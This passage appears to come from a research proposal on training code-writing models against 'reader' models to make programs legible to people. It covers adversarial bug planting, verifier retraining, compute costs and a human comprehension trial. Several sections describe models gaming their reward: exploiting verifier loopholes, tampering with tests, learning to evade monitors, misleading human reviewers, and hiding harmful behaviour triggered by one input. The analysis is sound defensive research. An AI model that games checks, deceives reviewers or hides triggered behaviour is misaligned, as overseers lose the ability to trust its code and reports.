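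The reader used for checking needs to keep learning, because an adversarial author trained against a frozen reader would eventually find a kind of bug that the reader always misses. Every candidate program would then get a similarly low checking score, and the author would learn nothing from these scores.

Retraining the reader risks adapting it to the author's habits. Suppose the author always calls its running total `t` and its previous value `u`. A reader trained on thousands of these programs will learn the convention, and its score will rise even though the code is no clearer to a developer seeing it for the first time. Kirchner et al. and Kim and Lee both limit this by resetting the verifier to its original parameters before each round. For code, the trainers could also include programs by people and other models in the reader's training data.

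A sensible compromise is to use a frozen reader to explain and modify the code, and to retrain a separate copy to check it. Nobody has compared this arrangement with the alternatives.

### One reader or several

Using readers from several model families would make it harder for the model writing the code to exploit the habits of any one of them. How much this helps depends on how the trainers combine the readers' scores. In this invented example, the first program suits two of the three readers unusually well.

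| Program | Reader A | Reader B | Reader C | Average | Lowest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Suits two readers | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Suits all three | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The second program ranks higher by lowest score, although the first has the better average. Using the lowest score therefore protects better against reader-specific code, but it is noisier because one unlucky set of attempts can decide the result.

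Using three readers doesn't have to triple the compute needed for scoring. The trainers can pick one reader at random for each problem, as long as that reader scores all eight candidate programs. If different readers scored different candidates, a program could get the highest score because the strongest reader scored it.

A pool of readers protects only against habits that its members don't share. The close agreement between Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B suggests that models from different companies may share many habits. Trainers should also keep at least one reader out of the pool to check later for code that suits only the readers used in training.

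### The training loop for code

The following procedure adapts the mathematics experiment to programs. It is a proposal whose parts researchers have mostly tried separately and for other purposes.

1. Split the problems into three sets, one for training the author, one for training the reader and one for final testing. This prevents a reader from scoring programs for a problem whose solutions it has already seen. Write hidden tests for every problem.
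2. Have the author write eight programs for each of its problems, and run the hidden tests. A program that fails gets no reward and goes no further.
3. Have an adversarial author edit copies of each passing program so that they still run but fail at least one hidden test. Make harmless edits of a similar size to other copies.
4. Retrain the checking reader from its original parameters. Use programs that both authors have written for the reader's set of problems, in this round and earlier ones, with equal numbers of correct and faulty versions.
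5. Have the readers explain, check and modify the author's passing programs, and combine the results into the reward described earlier. Reward the adversarial author for faulty versions that the reader accepts. Update both authors.
6. Return to step 2 with the new authors. Stop when the scores on a few problems set aside for monitoring no longer improve, or when the author's programs begin to fail more tests.

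Step 2 puts correctness first. The reward used in mathematics did the same, and it let the helpful and sneaky roles drift into different styles. Here, the faulty programs are small edits of the author's own programs, so the two have nearly the same style. This should reduce the drift, though only an experiment can confirm it.

The two authors can be one model with different instructions or two separate models. In the mathematics experiment, where one model played both roles, the helpful role became less accurate towards the end of each round. Kirchner and colleagues think the shared parameters may be responsible. Separate models would avoid this but need more memory.

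### Keeping the planted bugs realistic

An adversarial author is rewarded for bugs that are hard to find, which may not resemble the bugs programmers make. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (Choi, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) shows this problem in a single model trained both to plant bugs in correct Python programs and to repair them. For each task, the model planted four bugs and made four attempts to repair each one. A bug earned the full reward if some attempts succeeded and others failed, so the bugs got harder as the model improved.

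The bugs became harder, and the model got better at repairing them. But its performance on realistic bugs rose at first and then declined, most clearly on bugs that people had written or edited. Tests can show that a change breaks a program, but not whether a person would make that mistake.

Choi and colleagues corrected the drift with 900 reference bugs from people and other models. They gave the model extra reward for planting bugs that resembled these, and had it repair some of the reference bugs during training. The average repair rate rose from 29.1% to 36.1%. Either change alone added less than two points. As few as 50 reference bugs gave some benefit.

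Nearly all of the gain was on bugs in AI-written code. On bugs that people planted in human-written code, the rate rose only from 63.7% to 65.0%, a difference of about two programs out of 127. A reference set of only human bugs reached 67.5% on those programs, so trainers should choose reference bugs similar to the ones they most want the reader to catch.

The opposite failure is also possible. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) reports that with simple instructions, a bug-planting model settled into trivial one-line changes that taught the repairing model little. In the legibility loop, either failure would teach the author model to write code in which strange or trivial bugs stand out but ordinary ones remain as hard to see as before.

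Another limit of step 3 is that the reader never practises on bugs that the hidden tests miss. An edited copy counts as faulty only if it fails a hidden test, so the trainers must discard any copy that passes every test but might still be wrong.

### When weak verifiers checked code

Hammond and Adam-Day's programming task shows how the retraining in step 4 can go wrong. They took human solutions to Python coding challenges and had GPT-4o mini insert a subtle bug into half of them, typically by changing about seven characters. GPT-4o mini was also the verifier, while one or more copies of the stronger GPT-4o generated arguments about whether the program was correct. Both models went through eight rounds of training.

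Every form of exchange with the stronger model made the verifier somewhat more accurate than a verifier trained alone. The best forms improved accuracy by around 11%.

The verifier trained alone accepted too few programs from the start, and training made this worse. In each round, the researchers trained it only on those of its past judgements that were right. Suppose a verifier accepts 30% of correct programs and rejects 90% of faulty ones. Given 100 of each, it correctly accepts 30 and correctly rejects 90. The next round trains it on three rejections for every acceptance, even though half of the programs are correct.

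Hammond and Adam-Day fixed this by replacing the verifier's judgement with the true answer in some of the training examples. The verifier trained alone became much more accurate, while the average accuracy of the verifiers that exchanged messages changed little. So some of the original 11% advantage probably came from flawed training of the verifier used for comparison.

Training the reader on the true label of every program, as Kirchner and colleagues did, can avoid the problem in the legibility loop. Developers should also track the share of correct programs the reader accepts separately from the share of faulty ones, because a reader that rejects nearly everything can't distinguish clear programs from confusing ones.

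### What the loop costs

If readers attempt each of the three tasks eight times for each of eight programs, one problem takes 8 × 3 × 8 = 192 reader calls, and a single pass through 10,000 problems would take 1.92 million. In the checking task, the eight attempts each judge a different version of the program. Each problem also needs 64 calls to another model to rebuild programs from the explanations, and a few more calls to measure what the reader can do without the code.

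Lee and colleagues had their reader make one attempt per solution, which added about 7% to the computation for training. At that rate, 24 attempts per program would add roughly 170%. A smaller reader would take less computation, and long programs would take more.

The measured success rate is noisy even with eight attempts. If the true rate is 50%, the measured rate has a standard error of 0.18, and the difference between two such programs has a standard error of 0.25. The trainers can often save more compute by skipping unnecessary calls to the reader than by making fewer attempts per program. If half of the programs fail the hidden tests, skipping them reduces the number of calls to 96. The trainers can also drop problems that the reader solves without seeing the code.

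Training can also use less compute if the reward is based on the probability the reader assigns to the right answer instead of how often it produces that answer. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) rewards a teacher model for explanations that raise the probability a student model assigns to the correct solution. Computing this probability takes one pass through the text and gives a finer score than success or failure. For code, the reward could use the probability the reader assigns to a program's true output on a chosen input.

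An explanation can raise that probability without giving reasoning the student could follow, for example by hinting at the answer. The method therefore also penalises steps that the student would have found unlikely from the question alone. Applied to code, this penalty would have the same weakness as measurements of surprise, which reward familiarity. The trainers could use the reward for raising the probability and leave out the penalty.

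### Writing first, rewriting second

In the loop described so far, one model writes code that must be both correct and clear. Kim and Lee split these jobs between a solver and a translator, and the translator kept almost all of the solver's accuracy in mathematics. They finish training the solver before they start training the translator. The translator must then keep the solver's answer, while a sneaky translator receives the true answer so that it can argue for a different one.

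A faithful translator has to keep the solver's answer even when it is wrong. If it were also rewarded for convincing the verifier in these cases, it would learn to make mistakes persuasive. Kim and Lee therefore reverse the reward for wrong solutions, so that a translation scoring above average loses points in proportion to its score, while any other translation loses a flat 2 points. With four translations per solution, an above-average translation always loses less than 2 points, so the translator still does better by being fairly convincing.

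For programs, the translator becomes a rewriter that makes working code clearer without changing its behaviour. It should receive only programs that have passed the hidden tests, which removes most of the difficulty with wrong solutions. If a rewrite fails a test, the system can discard it and keep the original, so rewriting does not reduce accuracy as measured by the tests.

The weak point is that the tests can miss a change in the program's behaviour. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) explains that one differing output proves a rewrite changed the behaviour, but matching outputs are only evidence about the inputs tried.

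The two bit-counting functions, for example, agree on every whole number from zero upwards, so a rewriter that replaced the trick with the plain loop would pass any test on those numbers. For −1, the plain loop returns 1, but the trick never finishes, because Python treats a negative number as having endless 1s on the left. The specification excludes negative numbers, so neither function is wrong, but another part of a large system may depend on behaviour that nobody specified.

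Speed can change too. In binary, 2 to the power of 1,000 contains a single 1, so the trick needs one round, while the loop needs 1,001. The tests should therefore include time limits.

Differential fuzzing gives stronger evidence than a fixed set of tests. A tool generates many inputs, runs the original and the rewrite on each, and compares the outputs. The original supplies the right outputs, so nobody has to work them out. *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (2026) applied this to rewrites by six language models. All six had trouble preserving behaviour, despite instructions to avoid unsafe changes. Ordinary tests generated automatically are not enough. *SemaDiff* (2026) cites a study in which such tests missed some of the faults introduced by moving part of a function into a new function, one of the most common ways to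 tidy code.

If two programs differ on one random input in 1,000, a test on 1,000 random inputs will miss the difference 37% of the time, and a test on 3,000 will miss it 5% of the time. So 3,000 matching outputs are good evidence that the programs differ on fewer than one in 1,000 inputs of the kind generated.

Comparing the two programs on random inputs may be enough to catch accidental mistakes, which often affect many inputs. It offers almost no protection against a model that deliberately hides harmful behaviour triggered by one particular value, since random inputs would almost never include that value. If the original contains such behaviour and the rewriter leaves it out, every comparison will pass and a person will read a clear, harmless program. The rewrite must then be the version that runs, because otherwise reviewers would be trusting code they had never seen.

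## Detecting code that suits only the reader model

During training, the reader model's score can rise either because the code has become clearer or because the author model has learned what this reader gets wrong. The closest evidence on how to tell these causes apart comes from the run in which Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier.

That run had no helpful or sneaky role. In each round, the prover trained until fewer than 20% of its answers were correct. The researchers then added equal numbers of its correct and wrong solutions to the verifier's training data for the next round. Later verifiers were somewhat more robust, since the prover generally needed more training before its accuracy collapsed. But when the researchers attacked the verifiers with provers trained on other rewards, the later ones held up better only in some cases.

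Contractors judged solutions from the end of three successive rounds, and their accuracy did not differ significantly between rounds. These data come from the flawed pilot described earlier, so practice or tiredness could have hidden a real change. The solutions also came from the point at which the prover was mostly giving wrong answers, and the verifier was about a thousandth of the prover's size, one of the sizes that benefited less from this training. The run is weak evidence that training for convincingness can't help people, but it gives a reason not to treat a more robust verifier as a sign that people have benefited.

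### Why training finds the reader's mistakes

Training reinforces whatever scores well, so a bad habit can become more common if the author model already shows it occasionally and the reader model overrates the resulting code. This can happen without the author model searching for the reader model's mistakes.

Suppose 2% of an author's programs contain a reassuring comment that earns undeserved credit 60% of the time, and 0.1% contain an odd construction that always earns it. In 1,000 programs, the comment earns about 12 undeserved rewards and the construction earns about one. The comment will probably spread first, even though the construction fools the reader more reliably.

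Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested this reasoning in mathematics. They trained a small model against judges that sometimes accept worthless answers, such as a lone bracket. The model almost never wrote such answers on its own, so in most runs the researchers first trained it to write 14 kinds of them at different rates. It then exploited the judge in 12 of 36 main runs. In all 12, the first kind to spread was the one with the highest product of how often the model wrote it and how often the judge accepted it. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted the right kind in only six.

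The exploitation happened only on hard problems, which the starting model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On a hard problem, a worthless answer may be the only one in its batch to earn a reward, so training reinforces it strongly. Programs that the reader model almost never understands could create the same danger. Before training, trainers can sample the author model's programs, list their recurring patterns and test which ones raise the reader's score without making the code more readable.

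Mistakes that follow a pattern do more harm than random ones, because the model being trained can't learn to exploit random mistakes. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a small model on programming tasks whose tests it could tamper with, and penalised it when a monitor flagged cheating. Simulated monitors that made random mistakes in 10% or 30% of cases worked at least as well as real monitors whose accuracy before training was equal or higher.

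A rising total reward can hide all this. In *Beyond Execution*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained two code models with rewards that combined test results with easier checks, such as whether the program was valid Python. The total reward rose as they added checks, but mostly because the models satisfied the easy ones. One model solved 14.9% of a hard benchmark when trained on test results alone, but between 8.4% and 10.8% when trained on the combined rewards. The other model improved with the combined rewards. Under the formula proposed earlier, the author model can't trade correctness for legibility, but it can still raise the easiest of the three reader scores and neglect the others, which is a reason to track each score separately.

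The evidence on specific kinds of reader-specific code comes mostly from models judging existing text and code, or from training with other rewards.

### Comments that assert correctness

An author could try to persuade the reader that code is correct by saying so in a comment. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested this on 2,000 programs, half of them wrong, that people had submitted to beginners' programming contests in five languages. The researchers removed the existing comments, added one of six superficial cues that didn't change the program's behaviour, and asked six models whether each program was correct.

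One cue was the comment "correct code" at the top of the program. The table shows how it affected three judges of Python programs. Balanced accuracy, the checking score proposed earlier, is the average of the other two figures.

| Judge | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 84.7% → 92.2% | 63.1% → 51.0% | 73.9% → 71.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.2% → 82.8% | 80.7% → 65.3% | 72.5% → 74.1% |
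| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.0% → 83.3% | 83.5% → 58.1% | 66.3% → 70.7% |

All three judges accepted more wrong programs when the comment was present. The comment still slightly raised balanced accuracy for Claude and Llama, because they had been rejecting many correct programs and it made them accept more. The faulty copies carried the comment too, which should have cancelled its effect. An author model trained against either judge would therefore get slightly more reward for adding two uninformative words. Trainers can reduce this risk by adjusting the reader beforehand so that it is equally accurate on correct and faulty programs, or by retraining it against an adversarial author model whose faulty programs carry the same comments.

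The largest effect on GPT-4o came from comments that misdescribed the task, which cut its accuracy on correct Java programs by 26.7 percentage points, to 59.8%. Llama 3.1 70B lost 29.7 points. An author model gains nothing by making the reader reject its correct programs, but these judges evidently gave comments a lot of weight relative to the code, so a comment that correctly describes the task might hide a planted bug. Newer models may be harder to mislead, but size alone did not protect against false descriptions, which affected GPT-4o more than the smaller GPT-4o mini.

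Wong and colleagues found a related pattern emerging during training. When a model judge penalised cheating, 29% of the remaining cheating outputs included an explanation after the code, compared with 5% without a judge, but comments did not take up a larger share of the code.

### Code the reader already knows

A reader model can also recognise a program without working through it. In an example from *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026), a model has to predict the output of a Java program whose main method is named `binomialCoefficient`. The model recalls the mathematical formula and uses it to calculate the answer instead of following the code. Under a reward based on predicting outputs, this answer would count as evidence that the code is clear.

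An author model could exploit such recall by using textbook algorithms under their usual names wherever they fit, including tricks like bit-clearing. It is conjecture that training against a code reader produces this habit, though models do seem to favour familiar text. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes earlier work suggesting that model judges may prefer text they find easy to predict over text that is factually better.

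In the study that compared models with students, Le and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B, unlike the students, predicted outputs more accurately when the code lacked meaningful names. It got 23.4% right, compared with 15.6% with the original names. The researchers suggest that unfamiliar names discouraged superficial pattern matching.

People also recognise standard patterns, and experienced programmers may read them faster than custom solutions. An idiom is reader-specific only if it is familiar to the reader model but not to the people who will maintain the code.

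### Padding and repeated explanation

Padding gives a reader model more chances to find what it needs, and the model can read it with little effort. In code, padding might be comments that restate every line or a function that nothing uses. Kirchner and colleagues saw an extreme case in mathematics, where they got repetitive solutions with their smallest verifier.

Moon and colleagues padded programs with unused functions. Adding one function had mixed effects. Adding eight made Python programs five to six times as long, and Gemini 2.0 Flash then accepted more of the correct programs (89.3%, up from 79.7%) but rejected fewer of the wrong ones (about 47%, down from 63.5%). Its balanced accuracy fell from 71.6% to 68.0%, so the proposed checking score would discourage this padding, while a reward for acceptance alone would encourage it.

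Vocabulary can affect a judge model's scores more than length does. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic optimiser that rewrote a model's instructions to raise its scores from a judge model. Because the judge weighted certain keywords heavily, the optimiser had the model begin every explanation with boilerplate full of them. The same judge had matched human judgments 80% of the time on the 15 examples used to tune it, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54. A reader model that looks reliable on a handful of programs may therefore be much less reliable on the rest.

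Ordinary tools can find unused functions, and a cap on program length would limit the worst padding. Repeated explanation is harder to control because a comment that a professional finds redundant may help a beginner.

### Conventions within a model family

Suppose that whenever an author model writes a function to look up a customer's credit limit, it makes the function return −1 if there is no limit. A reader model from the same family may predict this because it was trained on similar data, but a developer might mistake −1 for an amount of money.

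Whether training would spread such conventions through code is also conjecture, but model judges often favour models from their own family in other kinds of text. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found the bias in every family it tested, even though no model judged its own answers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that judges gave higher scores to models more similar to them, so coming from the same company isn't the whole explanation.

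Errors that a judge shares with the model it grades are more dangerous than shared taste. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), judges mark wrong answers as correct when they would have made the same mistake, and they especially overrate models from their own provider. Adding a second checker from the same family is a poor remedy, since in *Chain-of-Models* (2026) it recovered only a fraction of the accuracy that a judge lost to misleading cues.

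### Fewer abstractions

Programmers avoid repetition by moving shared logic into a named function. A reader model that sees only a small part of a program may do better without such abstractions.

```python
def invoice_total(order):
    return round(order.net * 1.2, 2)

def refund_total(order):
    return round(order.net * 1.2, 2)
```

A reader model can explain either function without looking elsewhere. If both called a shared `add_tax` function in another file, the model would have to find that function or guess what it does. Short, self-contained tasks would therefore reward repeating the code. But a person changing the tax rate would need to find every copy, and might miss one in a large program.

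Nobody knows whether legibility training would lead to fewer abstractions. The closest evidence that a reward can do this comes from an experiment that had no reader model and used a reward that imitated human approval. Change requests that touch several parts of a program would help to prevent this effect.

### Human approval has its own version of the problem

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues had ten students judge whether AI-written programs were correct. In a pilot, they noticed that the students usually relied on two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests of each problem. This reward correlated with the students' verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as the students' verdicts correlated with one another (0.63).

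Training barely increased the share of correct programs, but the students approved more programs overall. They accepted 47.9% of wrong programs, up from 29.6% before training, even though they had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests. After training, the wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated branching, which made them harder to check by reading.

Later work casts doubt on how much of this the reward caused. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) found that the training system had cut off about a third of the programming prompts and limited answers to 384 tokens. The token limit could have pushed the model towards dense programs with few helper functions. The original experiment also had the model answer questions about stories, but the model and its judge lacked most or all of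 the text. When Chandna and colleagues restored the text and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the apparent cheating disappeared. They did not rerun the programming task or the human studies.

The programming result is therefore a poor measure of the size of the effect, and weak evidence that the reward itself reduced abstraction. The general risk remains, as Chandna and colleagues accept, because people approve some wrong programs and a model trained on approval has an incentive to write more of them. Wen and colleagues also found that a model trained on the full set of tests misled people far less often, which is a reason to make the hidden tests thorough whoever the reader is.

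### Five tests of a rising score

Trainers can look for code that suits only the reader model by changing the program or the reader and measuring the score again. A drop doesn't prove that the code has this problem, because the change may have removed good names or comments, which also help people.

| Test | What a drop may mean | When it is innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the comments | The reader relied on reassurance, or copied an explanation without following the code | The comments contain facts that the code can't express, such as the reason for a limit |
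| Replace names with meaningless ones | The reader recognised a familiar program instead of reading it | The names accurately describe what each part does |
| Use a reader from another family | The code relies on conventions that the author shares with the training reader | The new reader is worse at the task or the programming language in general |
| Use a stronger reader | The code exploits a weakness of the training reader | The stronger reader has noticed a real problem that the weaker one missed |
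| Use matched bugged code, with the same names and comments | The code reassures the reader whether or not it works | The planted bugs are unusually subtle, and people miss them too |

For the first four tests, trainers should compare programs from before and after training on the same problems. Suppose the reader's score rises from 0.60 to 0.80 during training, but only from 0.55 to 0.60 with the comments removed. The gain is 0.20 with comments and 0.05 without them, so about three-quarters of the 0.20 gain depends on comments. A stronger reader may gain little only because its score was already close to perfect before training.

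Another model can reword the comments without changing their meaning, to test whether they contain useful information. If the score stays near 0.80, the reader probably isn't responding to particular phrases. A similar test for names is to replace `count_ones` with `number_of_set_bits`, which means the same thing. If this lowers the score as much as a meaningless name does, the reader probably relied on recognising the original name.

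Neither test shows whether the reader checked the comments against the code. To test this, trainers can use a method from *Bias in the Loop* (2026), which adds a confident but subtly flawed explanation to a program without changing the code. If the reader repeats the flaw, it is following the explanation.

To make matched bugged code, the trainers plant the same kinds of bugs in programs written before and after training. If the reader accepts more correct programs after training but also accepts more of the faulty ones, the code may have become more convincing without becoming clearer. If the reader catches more bugs while still accepting the correct versions, that is better evidence that the code is clearer, at least to this reader.

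Adding these tests to the reward would train the author to pass them. Wong and colleagues found that the monitors with the most influence on training suppressed cheating best, but the model also learned to evade them more often. It is safer to use the tests only to decide when to stop or discard a run, and to save the reader kept out of training for the end. Code that passes all five tests may still depend on something that every model has learned and people haven't, so the final test has to involve human readers.

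## Testing whether people understand the code better

A trial to decide between the two predictions has to measure what people can do with programs written by models trained in different ways. The design proposed below borrows from experiments on related questions.

### Four author models from one starting point

All four author models begin as copies of the same model, and three of them receive further training.

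| Author model | Further training | What a comparison with the reader-trained model shows |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | None | Whether readability improved or only stopped declining |
| Correctness only | Reward for passing the hidden tests | Whether the reader-model reward adds anything |
| Correctness and style | The same, plus a reward for short functions and few branches | Whether a reader model is worth its cost |
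| Correctness and reader | The same as correctness only, plus the reader-model reward | |

The main comparison is with the model trained only for correctness. The comparison with the style-reward model also matters, because an automatic style check takes almost no compute, while the reader-model reward can take nearly 200 model calls per problem. Ideally, the trainers would repeat each kind of training several times, because a single run may turn out well by luck, and they can't detect that by testing more people on its programs.

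People should see programs for the same problems from all four models, and each program should pass the hidden tests before anyone plants a bug in it, because differences in correctness can distort the comparison. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. Half used an AI agent that edited their code directly. The others had a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent users scored much lower on questions about their own code, yet did slightly better when they later extended it without the agent. But they had started that task with more correct code, and their advantage reversed once the researchers accounted for this. In a legibility trial, a more accurate author model would gain the same kind of advantage without its code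 being any easier to understand.

Matching on correctness limits the trial to problems that all four models solve, which tend to be easy. In the mathematics experiment, however, people's accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not solve reliably. The trainers can keep harder problems in the trial by sampling many programs per problem, so that even a model that usually fails produces one that works.

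Code length needs a separate analysis. Among the agent users, those whose JavaScript had fewer lines and a smaller share of comments understood it better, although this finding was exploratory and came from 27 students. Comparing programs of similar length would show whether a gain came only from shorter code. This should not be the main analysis, because training itself changes length. If the reader-model reward produced long programs that slowed people down, a comparison limited to programs of similar length would hide that harm.

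### Why ratings alone will not do

People in the Java experiment often overestimated their own understanding, so asking people which programs look clearer is an unreliable substitute for testing them, though it would be much cheaper. Preference is also a poor guide, since Balepur and colleagues found that agent users recognised that they understood their code less well but still preferred the agent.

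De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro (2026) suggest in *From Absolute to Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction* that comparing two snippets may reduce the effect of differences in how people use a rating scale. But an experiment on repairing code shows that comparisons can also fail.

In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) recruited 30 Python programmers. Eleven were experts, including six olympiad medallists, and 19 were less experienced. They spent 177 hours repairing programs written by GPT-4, and the final test used 30 competition problems that GPT-4 had got wrong. Some people received the original program, while others received a version that a model had split into smaller functions, each with a description of its subtask. The researchers checked that both versions gave the same outputs on the test cases, so the split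 had not fixed the bug.

To find out which splits help, the researchers had people repair programs split in different ways and comment on what had helped or hindered them. They then gave five pairs of better and worse splits as examples to models that criticised, revised and ranked new splits. The less experienced group fully repaired 63.3% of the resulting programs, compared with 30.0% of the originals. The experts' rate rose from 56.7% to 90%. Splitting made little difference on easy problems, so a trial with only easy problems could miss a real benefit.

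The researchers also asked people which of two split programs would be more helpful, without having them repair either. Their answers agreed with the measured value for repair 49.5% of the time, which is about chance. A standard complexity score agreed 48.4% of the time, while GPT-4 reached 78.1% after seeing examples from real repairs. A simple rule that moved every loop and `if` statement into its own function also helped people less than the learned splits did. These results give some reason to think that a reader-model reward could beat a style reward.

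This is encouraging evidence that AI can restructure code in ways that help people. However, the guidance came from human repairs, and the researchers used examples instead of reinforcement learning. Splitting programs to help people also helped a weaker model, raising GPT-3.5's accuracy at judging GPT-4's programs from 6.1% to 22.4% on one benchmark. Legibility training depends on the reverse, that changes chosen to help a weaker model also help people. Wen and colleagues did not test the kind of subtle bugs that people tend to overlook.

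### What people would do

Each person would complete three kinds of task in a session of just under two hours, on a different problem each time.

| Task | What the person does | How it is scored | Number and time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check | Decides whether a program meets its specification and marks any faulty line | Share of right verdicts, separately for correct and faulty programs | 10, five minutes each |
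| Predict | Writes down the output for a given input | Right or wrong | 4, three minutes each |
| Change | Adds a requested feature | Hidden tests of the new and old behaviour | 1, thirty minutes |

The main task is to check whether a program is correct, because this shows whether people catch errors. Half of the programs should contain a planted bug, and the kinds of bug should be the same across programs from all four author models. Asking participants to mark the faulty line helps to distinguish those who found the bug from those who guessed.

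People should not be able to run the code in the checking and prediction tasks. Wen and colleagues allowed this in their study of misleading programs, and some wrong programs passed every test the students wrote. Running tests is a realistic way to review code, but the results depend on which tests people choose as well as how well they understand the code. In the change task, people need to run the program, as they would at work.

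A test of understanding needs more than one task because a single type of question can miss a difference. In the tic-tac-toe experiment, people who used an agent did worse on three of four question types, but not on questions about how the page would behave if a piece of code changed.

Speed and accuracy are both important in the change task, and Wen and colleagues' repair study combined them in one measure. They recorded the share of tests that the program passed at each moment and took the area under that curve:

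```text
value for repair = ∫₀ᵀ (share of tests passed at time t) dt
```

Suppose a program passes 40% of the tests at first and all of them once the person has finished. Over a 30-minute task, finishing after 10 minutes gives a score of 0.4 × 10 + 1 × 20 = 24, while finishing after 25 minutes gives 0.4 × 25 + 1 × 5 = 15. Someone who never finishes still gets a score, so the analysis can include them.

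Reviewers should record their confidence with each verdict, because a wrong reviewer who is certain won't ask for help, as an unsure one might. Their pay has to reward reporting it honestly. In the study of misleading programs, students earned $9 for a right verdict given with full confidence, $1 for a wrong one, and $2 for saying they were unsure. A student who was guessing could expect $5 from claiming certainty and only $2 from admitting doubt. Wen and colleagues deliberately discouraged "unsure" answers, and they warn against treating the confidence figures as true probabilities.

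A better scheme subtracts a penalty equal to the square of the gap between the stated probability and the truth. Someone with no idea loses 0.25 points by answering 50% and an average of 0.5 points by claiming certainty.

### Blinding and separate groups

Participants should not know which model wrote a program or what the trial is comparing. An automatic formatter can remove differences in layout, but some differences in style will remain. Every model should have the same share of faulty programs, so that participants can't use style to guess whether a program is faulty. The analysts should work with coded labels for the models, and publish their main measure and stopping rules before they see any results.

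The order of the programs must be random, to avoid the flaw in the pilot by Kirchner and colleagues.

Studies should test novices and professionals as separate samples and report their results separately. A comment on every line might help a student but slow down an experienced developer, and averaging the two groups could make these effects cancel out. A short skills quiz at the start would help account for differences in skill within each group. In the tic-tac-toe experiment, scores on such a quiz strongly predicted how well students understood their code, whichever tool they had used.

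### How many people the trial needs

Suppose people judge 60% of the correctness-only model's programs correctly, and the trial should detect a rise to 70%. These figures are plausible for a hard checking task, since students in the study of misleading programs judged 68.7% of programs correctly before the model's training and 54.3% afterwards.

The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the chosen size (80% power), with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect. The number of independent judgements per group is then:

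```text
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.6)²
  ≈ 353
```

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. The middle bracket measures how much single judgements vary, and the last term is the square of the difference to be detected.

Ten judgements by one person are not independent, since some people read code better than others. If the correlation between one person's judgements is 0.1, the required number of judgements grows by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9. Each group then needs about 671 judgements, or 68 people making ten each. Four groups need 272 people, and testing both novices and professionals doubles this to 544.

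A trial of this size is feasible. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) lists an earlier experiment in which 208 people made 2,067 predictions of what JavaScript snippets would output, about ten each. At the repair study's rate of $30 an hour, paying 272 novices for two hours each would cost about $16,000, and professionals would cost more.

The required sample size depends heavily on these assumptions. Detecting a rise from 60% to 65% would take about 279 people per group instead of 68. The change task is also much less sensitive than the checking task because each person does it only once. With 68 people per group, the smallest rise it could reliably detect is from 60% to about 81%. The improvements in the repair study were larger than that, but a reader model may not produce gains of the same size.

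The trial could use fewer people if everyone saw programs from all four models, because differences in skill between people would then largely cancel out. If each person did 12 checks, three per model, about 106 people would be enough. But people might carry habits from one model's style to another's, so separate groups may still be better for the change task.

The number of problems matters as much as the number of people. If the benefit of training varies between problems with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, using ten problems leaves a standard error of at least 4.7 points, however many people take part. The trial needs a total standard error of about 3.6 points. Using 60 problems reduces the contribution from variation between problems to 1.9 points.

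### What happened when developers inherited AI-assisted code

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial much closer to everyday maintenance, with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first stage, developers added a feature to a Java web application for finding recipes, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second stage, 75 new developers each received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI. Forty worked on code written with AI help and 35 on code written without it.

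| Result of the second stage | Code written with AI | Code written without AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Median time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| Average CodeHealth afterwards (1 to 10) | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Median share of lines covered by tests | 70% | 70% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The 95% interval for time ran from 90 minutes faster with the AI-assisted code to 38 minutes slower. That range includes a large speedup, no effect and a considerable slowdown, so the result doesn't establish that the two kinds of code were equally easy to extend.

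The researchers calculated that they needed 128 people in the second stage to detect a medium-sized effect. With 75, they had a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. They fell short mainly because only a third of the 225 developers assigned to the second stage submitted a working solution. Recruitment was less of a problem, since 449 people had signed up.

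Such heavy dropout can also distort a comparison. If one kind of code is harder to extend, more people may give up on it, and those who finish may look just as fast as the other group. A legibility trial should therefore count everyone who opens a program and treat giving up as a failure.

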